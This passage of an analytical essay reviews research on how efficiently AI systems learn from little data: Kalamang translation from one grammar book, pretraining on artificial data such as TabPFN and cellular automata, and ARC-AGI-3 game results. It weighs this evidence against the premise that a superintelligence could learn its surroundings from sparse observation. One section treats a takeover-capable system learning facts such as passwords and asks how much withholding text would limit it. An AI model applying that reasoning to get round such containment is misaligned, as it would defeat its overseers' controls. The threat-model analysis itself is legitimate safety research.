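The title calls this learning "non-Bayesian" because memorising is the correct Bayesian strategy for a learner whose prior covers only the pretraining tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in three settings but describe both strategies as Bayesian. In their account, the memorising strategy has a prior over the tasks seen in training, while the generalising one has a prior over the whole family those tasks came from. A network moves towards whichever strategy better balances accuracy and simplicity.

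Later work also found limits. Wurgaft and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues found that networks with a moderate number of pretraining tasks learned to generalise, then lost the ability as training went on because they memorised the tasks. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of a second, higher threshold in the number of tasks, above which the network cannot store them all and continues to generalise. They also note that recognising a familiar task takes a shorter prompt than working out a new one.

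The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports on 480 small transformers trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, with the spread of the tasks, measured as an angle, also varied. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range could handle new tasks inside that range but failed outside it. Models handled tasks far from the training range only when the spread reached about 120 degrees, and adding layers did not lower that figure.

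The new tasks in the Raventós experiment had the same form as the old ones, with eight hidden numbers and the same kind of noise. In the standard run, the network trained on 128 million problems of 16 examples each, or about two billion examples, to be able to solve a new problem from 16. Its marginal efficiency was near the best possible, but its from-scratch efficiency, which counts those two billion examples, was very poor. Ridge regression solves the same problems without prior training, because statisticians have already worked out the formula.

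Nobody knows where the threshold lies for language. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or count them. The best evidence for language comes from testing models on tasks they were almost certainly not trained on.

### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it to create a test called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the test supplies a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations. The grammar is about 500 pages long. A model receives some or all of this material in its prompt and has to translate sentences it has not seen.

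The usual score, chrF, measures from 0 to 100 how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results for translation from English into Kalamang. The best early models scored 45.8, partly because they could read only extracts from the book. A linguist who worked from the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, scored 59.1. Google's technical report, as quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, concluded that the model learned "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

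Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It scored 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with both. So most of its score came from the materials in the prompt, and the sentence pairs alone produced almost all of that gain.

The scores make the comparison with a person look more reliable than it is. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) state in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that the models, including Gemini, failed to match the human. That conflicts with the score of 59.1, but a two-point lead for either side means little because the standard deviations in Shaw's rerun are about three points. The test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction. The human translator may also have learned from the test sentences while translating them, and in Google's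 study the same person helped rate both the model's translations and their own.

Some models may have seen Kalamang in training, which would make their learning look faster than it was. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a Chinese model that scored lowest without any materials, suggests that rival models' training data probably included some Kalamang. But whatever GPT-4.1 had read earlier, it could do very little without the prompt, scoring 17.4.

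### Example sentences and explanations

A person who learns from a grammar book reads the rules and applies them. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models do this too. The paper separates the Kalamang grammar's translated examples from its explanations and gives each separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller relative of the model in Google's study. It scores the translations with chrF++, which is similar to chrF but also accounts for word order.

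| Material in the prompt | Approximate tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five matching sentence pairs for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but provide nearly all of its benefit. The explanations alone raised the score from 11.0 to 22.6. But when the researchers compared many prompts, they could predict each prompt's score from the share of the test sentences' words it contained. Once they controlled for this overlap, the explanations added nothing significant.

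They also fine-tuned a small translation model, with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse when translating into English, scoring 28.6. So, in at least one direction, in-context learning was no more efficient with this data than ordinary training of a suitable model.

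Shaw and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa but little digital text. GPT-4.1 translated English into Kanuri using a dictionary and either a 373-page grammar or only the grammar's 2,001 example sentence pairs. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri did the same task with the dictionary and full grammar. Native speakers then translated the results back into English, and an English speaker judged how well the meaning was preserved. On a scale where 100 matches a native speaker's translation, GPT-4.1 scored 29 with the sentence pairs and 21 with the full grammar, and the linguist scored 27.

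The margins of error are about 7 points, so these differences are uncertain, but all three scores are low. The sentences were longer and more natural than the Kalamang ones, and neither the machine nor the linguist could translate them well from one book.

The strongest challenge to Aycock and colleagues comes from Petty and colleagues, who generated pairs of invented languages with new vocabularies. They gave GPT-5 only the grammar, which included a rule for translating each word, and a sentence to translate. With the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, GPT-5 was almost always exactly right. It must have been applying the rules, because it had no example sentences to copy. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It tended to err by picking the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated.

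*Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models can use real grammar rules if somebody has worked out how the rules apply to each sentence. The researchers tested models on Xibe, from northwest China, and Chintang, from Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant rules. Another arranged the same rules as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, based on a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure already marked. For Chintang, the second prompt raised a 4-billion-weight model's quality score by 23 points out of 100. Models trained to write such analyses themselves learned the format but often got the content wrong.

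Together, these results suggest that Aycock and colleagues were right about the models they tested, but that the limit they found is not general. Models can learn from stated rules, but they have difficulty finding the right rule among thousands and applying it correctly. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, and they seem likely to find this easier.

### What the learner already knew

Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate simple Kalamang sentences from a book of roughly 100,000 words. A child hears that many words in a month, by the lowest estimate. The model did about as well as a trained linguist, so its marginal efficiency was close to a skilled person's, at least on this task. This counts against Patel's view that models are bad at learning additional skills.

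The linguist brought a lifetime of language and professional training to the task, and Gemini had pretraining text in many languages. Even the small translation model had learned to translate among some 200 languages before anyone gave it Kalamang. In contrast, the humans in *That Alien Message* had no dictionary linking the aliens' world to their own, and the superintelligence with a webcam had read nothing.

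A field linguist had also already observed people speaking Kalamang. The resulting grammar divides sentences into their parts and gives the meaning of each, so a reader can see that "bal" means dog and "sor" means fish. A system that could only watch people speak would have to work out these meanings from what the speakers were doing at the time, and models trained on children's head-camera video are still poor at that. A translation test also doesn't require the learner to choose its own observations, as learning by acting does.

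A real system capable of takeover would have pretraining, so the Kalamang experiments are a better guide to how it would learn arbitrary facts about its surroundings, such as passwords. GPT-4.1, with the same weights, scored more than three times as high with the Kalamang materials as without them. Withholding data about facts of this kind therefore does limit a system.

But the amount of text to withhold is small. Gemini translated into Kalamang better with a few well-chosen sentence pairs than with the whole book. The full collection of pairs is only about 16,000 tokens, which is no more text than a single leaked manual could supply.

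## Networks prepared on artificial data

The superintelligence with the webcam has thought a great deal but observed almost nothing. The most similar existing systems are neural networks that researchers train on computer-generated data before giving them real data.

These networks have very low from-scratch efficiency, because that measure counts artificial data as well as real data. But a system cut off from the outside world could generate artificial data itself, using only computation. The sparse-data premise therefore depends on how many real observations the network needs afterwards.

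### Practising on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind built something like a miniature version of Yudkowsky's reasoner, which simulates every simple universe. They generated their training data with a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. They programmed it in a language with only seven instructions.

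1. A generator types instructions at random. Any particular long program is much less likely to turn up than a particular short one.
2. The machine runs the program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and records up to 256 symbols of output.
3. A neural network learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

Many different programs print the same opening symbols, so the network cannot identify which one produced them. It predicts best by averaging the predictions of every program that fits the output so far, weighted by how often the generator produces each one. Because the generator produces short programs more often, this average is Solomonoff induction. The argument requires unlimited training data, no limits on the programs, a network able to represent the result and a training method able to find it. The researchers call the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

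The researchers trained each network on 64 million sequences, or about 16 billion symbols. No one can calculate the ideal learner's error, so they compared the networks' errors with an upper limit on it. Every network's error was below the limit, and larger networks had the lowest errors. However, the limit is loose, and the ideal learner's error might be far lower than the networks', so the comparison does not establish how close they came to the ideal.

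A narrower test used sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An exact optimal predictor exists for these sequences, and the largest transformer matched it after training on them. But networks trained on random programs gained only a little accuracy on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Training of this kind can bring a network closer to the bit bound in the apple example, but even perfect training would not lower the bound, because it would only give the network the Solomonoff prior. The network would not have seen the right theory in training either, since random typing would produce an 8,192-bit program for it about once in 2⁸¹⁹² attempts.

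### From random programs to real data

The no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory holds that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) argues that training on the output of random programs can still prepare a network for real data, under the very broad assumption that some computational process generated that data. Patterns such as repetition are common in the output of computations, so a network can learn to expect them before it has any data from the world.

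Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, which turned them into partly predictable strings, and trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer predicted real text and code better than chance. On some of the test datasets, it also beat a simple model that counts how often each character follows the previous few. Larger transformers did better.

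*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) improved on random typing. One network, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, and a second, the learner, predicts their output. Both start with random weights. The generator's reward depends on whether a program would push the learner's weights further along the path of its recent training. This favours programs that the learner has not mastered but that build on what it has been able to learn. Rewarding the generator simply for output that is hard to predict would fail, because pure noise is the hardest to predict.

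The generator found a program for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. The researchers found no such program among 164 million drawn at random. The only recognisable mathematical family in that sample was simple arithmetic sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7.

The networks had fewer than 25 million weights and trained on up to 34 billion tokens of program output. As training computation grew, their predictions of real text, images, speech and melodies improved steadily, at rates comparable to those of models trained directly on such data. Training on randomly typed programs led to much slower improvement. The networks could also learn tasks from examples. One network, given pairs of numbers with their sums, first copied earlier numbers, and its predictions became less confident when that failed. After about four examples it could add the last four binary digits correctly, and after eight it could also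 add the first four.

This is the best existing evidence that a learner can acquire useful habits without observing anything. Looking back for an earlier case, copying, reversing and trying out a rule are useful in almost any world that follows rules. But during the tests the learner could observe up to 4,096 bytes of the text or picture it was given, so part of what improved was probably its ability to learn from those bytes.

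Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by splitting the data term in Hoffmann's scaling law into two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u is the amount of universal structure the model has learned from, meaning patterns that many kinds of data share. D_c is the amount of contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world. Self-play increases only D_u, so the D_c term stays constant and the loss levels off above E however long training lasts.

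The formula is an interpretation, and the experiments did not measure the two amounts separately. But the distinction is hard to dispute, and the researchers accept that contingent facts have to be learned by interacting with the world.

### Predicting from small tables

*Learning Universal Predictors* aimed to cover every computable world. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) prepared a network for just one kind of problem, filling in a column of a table. A hospital might have a table with one row per patient, columns for age and blood pressure, and a last column recording who had a stroke. The task is to predict the last column for new patients.

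The usual methods fit a new model to each table. Hollmann's network, TabPFN, trained once on about 100 million artificial tables, and its weights then stay fixed. To make a table, the generator works as follows:

1. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects, with arrows from each cause to what it affects.
2. It feeds random numbers in at the start of the diagram. Each arrow transforms the numbers with a random function, such as a small neural network or a set of if-then rules, and adds noise. One run through the diagram makes one row.
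3. It picks some points in the diagram as columns and one as the target.
4. It makes the table messier, for instance by stretching a scale or sorting numbers into bins.

During training, the network had to predict target values that were missing from some rows of each table. This took two weeks on eight graphics cards. The trained network processes a new real table in one pass and predicts its unknown targets by in-context learning, with the rows whose targets are known as the examples. Attention compares each cell with the others in its row and then with the others in its column, and the network gives a probability for every possible answer.

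Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Its strongest rival was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers scored each method from 0 for the worst result on a dataset to 1 for the best. On the datasets where the target was a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 after 2.8 seconds per dataset, and CatBoost averaged 0.822 after four hours of tuning.

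To measure how much less data TabPFN needed, the researchers gave it only half the rows. It did about as well as CatBoost with default settings and all the rows, so training on 100 million artificial tables helped about as much as doubling the real data. That is useful to a hospital, but far from replacing a thousand observations with three. One likely reason the reduction isn't larger is that the table omits much of what determines whether a patient has a stroke, and a learner can average out that noise only with data from more patients.

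Another of their tests resembles the apple example. Light that passes through two narrow slits lands on a screen in bright and dark bands. TabPFN took 1.2 seconds to predict the pattern from the positions of 1,000 photons, and its prediction was more accurate than that of a tuned CatBoost. It produced a curve of the brightness at each point. It did not derive the wave theory of light, which explains the bands and also predicts what a third slit would do.

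The successors handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the network, describes a version for tables of up to a million rows. A variant that uses extra computation on each table ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard set of 51 datasets. It won 96 percent of its comparisons with the best method not prepared on artificial data.

BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, includes tests on new groups, such as a hospital or country absent from the training rows, and on later periods. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but conventional neural networks tuned for each dataset did best on new groups, later periods and the largest tables. This is partly due to size, since TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods for new groups and later periods on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Preparation on artificial data therefore seems to help most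 when the table is small and the new cases resemble the old ones. Even then, an advantage is not guaranteed. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found the older methods just as good for medical data.

### Cellular automata before English

Language is much less regular than a table, which has a fixed form. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether artificial data with no words in it could help a language model. The data were sequences of 12 by 12 grids, with each cell in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random weights sets each cell's new state from the old states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Each sequence has its own rule, which the language model has to work out from the first few grids to predict the later ones.

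The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program could not shrink below half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of grids and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. These models had 4 to 6 percent lower perplexity than models that started untrained, and 8.6 percent lower in the best case. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 6 percent reduction in perplexity lowers the loss by about 0.06. The models trained on grids also matched the final performance of the other models with 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Training on the grids first helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

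Most of the benefit came through the attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that resetting these layers to random values after the grid training removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part of the models. During that training, the layers also developed many units that search for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern, much like the search Gibson and colleagues traced in their tiny transformer. This fits the idea that methods of inference learned on grids carry over to English.

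Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, cast doubt on the size of the effect. When they repeated one of the experiments, grid training again improved the model, by 5.4 percent. Then they changed the spread of the random numbers that represent the tokens at the start of training. This improved the model without grid training by 9 percent, and the difference between the two models disappeared. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for poorly chosen starting numbers.

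They also asked whether the grids were worth the computing they required. They gave every model the same total amount of computing and used between 1 and 10 percent of it on artificial data, either grids or one of two other kinds. This never gave a lower loss on ordinary text than using all the computing on text. The result held both when text was plentiful and when the models had only 100 million tokens of it and had to repeat them.

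That result nearly settles the matter for a developer with plenty of text, but it is less decisive for the premise, which concerns a learner with little data and ample computing power. The models in the test with 100 million tokens had roughly 600 million weights. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the computing budget allowed only two to three passes through the text. Earlier research that Stern and colleagues cite found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, so the test stopped before repetition had lost much of its value.

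Stern and colleagues found that adding artificial data without reducing the amount of text helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting values. By a billion tokens the benefit was gone. This is what one would expect if artificial data teaches habits that a model can also learn from enough text. However, the habits may not last. Once training switched to text, the models quickly got worse at predicting the artificial data. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve their predictions of text.

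### What the makers of the data know

TabPFN was not trained on any real tables, but its makers had studied many and used what they learned to design the generator that produced its artificial training data. They gave the generator cause-and-effect diagrams, if-then rules and missing values to imitate real tables, and they chose its settings to cover situations they expected to meet. When benchmarks revealed weaknesses on tables with many columns or with separate groups of rows, Prior Labs adjusted the generator to produce more tables of those kinds.

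It is hard to say how much these choices contribute, because developers usually change the network at the same time. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes this problem with an earlier TabPFN, and it also applies to version 3.5, which is a much larger network. But the generators do leave something out, since further training on real tables can improve TabPFN, according to *TabICLv2* (2026), a report on a rival network.

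The broader generators contain less human knowledge, but still some. Lee and colleagues found that web text benefited most from complex grids and code from simpler ones, so choosing the best grids requires knowing what kind of data the network will learn next. Cowsik and colleagues used real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and chose the generator's reward after trying several. They also compared self-play with training on sentences from artificial grammars. The grammars were better preparation for text and code, and self-play was better for images, music and speech. Knowing that the task will be language therefore helps, because a learner that doesn't know has to prepare for every kind of data.

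A superintelligence could presumably design its own generator, and do it better than people can. But it would need to know what to prepare for. Li and Teng give a formula for the cost of getting this wrong. Suppose that no environment is more than C times as probable in real use as it was in training, and let η again be the predictor's average shortfall from the ideal, in bits. Its total error in real use is then at most on the order of

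log C + Cη

For a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit, the formula gives about 11 if the real situation made up one in a thousand of the training examples (C is 1,000). If it made up one in a billion, the formula gives about a million, which is hardly a guarantee. To make a generator produce the real situation at the higher rate instead of the lower one, its designer has to know something about that situation, and this knowledge has to come from observation.

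## Learning unfamiliar games in few moves

The observations a learner needs are easy to count in a game because each move produces one. A player also chooses what to observe next, which a superintelligence watching an apple through a fixed webcam could not do.

A player who can choose what to test can learn a game from much less data. Suppose a lever in a game works only above a certain height, and the boundary could lie at any of 1,024 heights. A player who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds it in ten tries, because each try halves the possibilities. A player who can only watch tests at random heights must wait until the heights just above and just below the boundary have both come up, which takes about 1,500 tries on average.

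### From 38 days of Atari to two hours

The first game-playing neural networks learned very slowly. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari video games from screen images, but it trained on about 200 million frames of each game, or 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating about 18 years of human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

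The Atari 100k benchmark tests how quickly agents learn by allowing them only 100,000 steps in each game. The agent repeats every action for four frames, so it gets 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, so it beat the human player in at least half of the games. It started with random weights and used 500 times fewer frames than DQN, a far larger gain in from-scratch efficiency than anyone has measured for language models.

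Most of the method consists of learning a model of the game and using it in place of the game itself:

1. A neural network learns from the recorded play to predict what each action will lead to and how many points it will bring.
2. Before each move, the agent samples a few possible actions and uses the network to simulate what would follow. It spends more simulations on the actions that look best.
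3. The agent trains itself to prefer the actions that came out well in these simulations.
4. It goes back over old recordings with its improved network and learns more from them than it could the first time.

The agent still does badly in some games where points are rare and come only after a long series of correct moves, because it can't plan towards a reward until it has found one by chance.

Dreamer, a related line of agents, practises whole stretches of play inside the learned model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap took this furthest with Dreamer 4 (2025), which learned to simulate the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then practised only in its own simulation and became the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions. Earlier agents that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much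 data and done worse. The simulator learned most of what actions do even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of the player's keyboard and mouse inputs.

These agents support the idea behind *That Alien Message* better than the text experiments, in which unlimited computing helped only about as much as having five times the data. But an imagined game contains only what the agent has learned from the real one. Dreamer 4 could practise mining for diamonds because its recordings showed people mining, and those recordings lasted 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

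### Hiding the familiar cues

People usually need only minutes to understand a new video game. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much of that speed comes from what players already know. They built a simple platform game and made versions that each removed one kind of cue. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In another, background textures hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use. Others made things with the same function look different, or turned the game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

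Each change slowed people down. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, although the rules and the players' general intelligence had not changed. Players explored almost at random, and many reported that they had memorised which moves worked. A curiosity-driven learning program, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, was barely slowed by most of the changes because it had never used those cues. It did slow down when similar things stopped looking alike.

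So at least nine tenths of the players' speed in the ordinary game depended on the cues. The experiment doesn't establish what accounts for the rest, because players of the hardest version still had many useful abilities and assumptions. They could see shapes and find their way around a space, they understood that pressing a key moves something, and they expected objects to persist and events to have causes. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) instead gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need.

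Both results make the sparse-data premise look less plausible for a mind in a completely unfamiliar environment. A superintelligence might do much better than a person in the masked game, but it too would be unable to tell from the picture on the screen which hypotheses to try first.

### Puzzles with a handful of examples

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A grid has at most 900 cells, each in one of ten colours, so it contains at most about 3,000 bits. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds.

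For five years, making language models larger hardly improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, this changed when models began to reason at length before answering. The examples were the same, so the models had made better use of them by reasoning longer. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the first set and 95.8 percent on the second.

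Some of that progress may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers in a puzzle to the correct colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although its prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them.

CompressARC, a program by Isaac Liao and colleagues, avoids this problem because it has no pretraining. It starts with an untrained network for each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, on the principle that the rule behind the examples should also make the answer easy to describe. ARC Prize reports that it scores about 20 to 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that this approach doesn't extend well to harder puzzles. When pretraining data is counted, no other system in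 this comparison learns so much from so little, although people still had to design a network suited to coloured grids.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules the player has met so far.

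The designers tried to make earlier experience useless without taking away the basic assumptions that players kept in Dubey's experiment. The games contain objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, forces like gravity, and things that seem to pursue goals, but no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

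The score measures marginal efficiency in actions. For each level it compares the number of actions the system took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels carry more weight, an unfinished level scores zero, and the final score is the average over all games. Only actions that affect the game count, so more thinking does not lower the score. The test therefore lets a system use more thought to make up for fewer observations, which is the exchange the premise relies on.

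Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed a level on their first attempt at the game. It leaves out everyone who gave up, so a typical person would score well below 100 percent. OpenAI estimated from the recorded games that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the 25 public games.

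### From half a percent to 100

When the foundation launched the test, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 percent on a set of 55 games that developers cannot see. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the failures of the next two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The analysts read 160 replays and found that the models often identified what a single action did but drew wrong conclusions from it about the whole game. The models also dropped correct hypotheses and kept wrong ones.

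Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished almost everything. The table gives results on the hidden games under two test setups. A harness is the software that shows a model each frame and passes its move back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

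| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the prize results of 4 December, attributes that score to the provider adapter and gives 70.3 percent for the standard harness. The difference between the two scores comes from memory, since the model's weights are the same in both.

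With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need much more exploration than a person. Instead, the models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people.

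The games provide very little data. A frame of 4,096 cells at 4 bits each holds 16,384 raw bits, so 450 frames hold as many raw bits as one webcam picture of the apple. The sixth level of one of the public games takes about 50 actions. If each action returns one frame, a player sees about a ninth as many raw bits in that level as the webcam picture holds.

The prize competition is separate from these scores and has different rules. Its winning entries are open source and can run offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent, so quick learning of this kind does not require access to the largest commercial models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 percent, up from a winning score of about 24 percent in 2025.

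### Remembering what one has worked out

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July had puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 frames at one character per cell.

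Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model also wrote one-sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to start over on every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the foundation responded that its official scores use one standard setup, without developer-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair.

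That is reasonable for comparing developers, but the adapter scores seem more relevant to the premise. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a system attempting a takeover would presumably have memory too. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

Memory also mattered more than the length of reasoning. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5 percent on the low reasoning setting to 62.7 percent on the highest. With the adapter, it scored 98.0 percent on the low setting and 96.7 percent with reasoning set to "none".

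### Writing the rules down as a program

Other researchers improved scores by making a model work more like a physicist. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built harnesses around the same idea:

1. The model decides which cells belong together as objects and which properties of those objects matter.
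2. It writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action.
3. The harness runs the program on the moves made so far, and the model corrects it wherever a prediction was wrong.
4. The model looks for a winning series of moves inside the program, then plays it in the real game.
5. If the game does something unexpected, the model revises the program and plans again.

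Rodionov's agent also rewrites its program to make it simpler, as a practical stand-in for the preference for short programs in Solomonoff induction.

Zeng and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games with two Claude models, and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures are somewhat generous. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, so the score left out the moves of the worse attempt. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and people who build a harness can study them first. A harness tuned this way can fail on other games. In the foundation's example, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one public game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it.

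This criticism was much weaker by September, because GPT-6 Astra did similar things without being told to. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. When the foundation let it run code, it wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added others to handle combat, track moving patrols and check its predictions against what it saw. Even GPT-5.6 Sol did not need a program when it worked as a coding agent at its maximum setting. It kept its model of the game in ordinary text and finished every public level with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize (2026) also describes an entry, built on a smaller open model, that had its best run with all its extra components switched off.

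This matters for Silas Barta's objection that people had done most of the equation finders' work before the search began. In these games, the model starts with 4,096 coloured cells and works out the objects, the rules and the goal for itself. Three language models from 2025 could not spot an inverse-square law in an unlabelled column of numbers, but a year later models routinely make sense of unlabelled observations, at least in games like these.

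### Pretraining, price and simple worlds

This is the closest evidence from existing systems to what the premise describes. A machine enters an unfamiliar environment, observes it briefly, infers how it works and acts on that inference more efficiently than most people. These scores are evidence against any argument made before 2026 that machines are bound to need far more experience than people in a new situation.

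These scores measure marginal efficiency, however, and don't count the text used in pretraining, which includes descriptions of thousands of video games and the code of many of them. Removing letters and pictures of keys from the games reduces this advantage, but people still designed them for other people to enjoy and solve. In Li and Teng's terms, the situation at test time was probably not much rarer for the model than situations in its training. An environment that nobody designed might be far rarer.

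A model released in September could also have been trained on imitations of games that came out in March. The foundation warned about this at the launch and made the hidden games different from the public ones to reduce the benefit. Some independent evidence suggests that such training doesn't fully explain the results. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included a great deal about the original.

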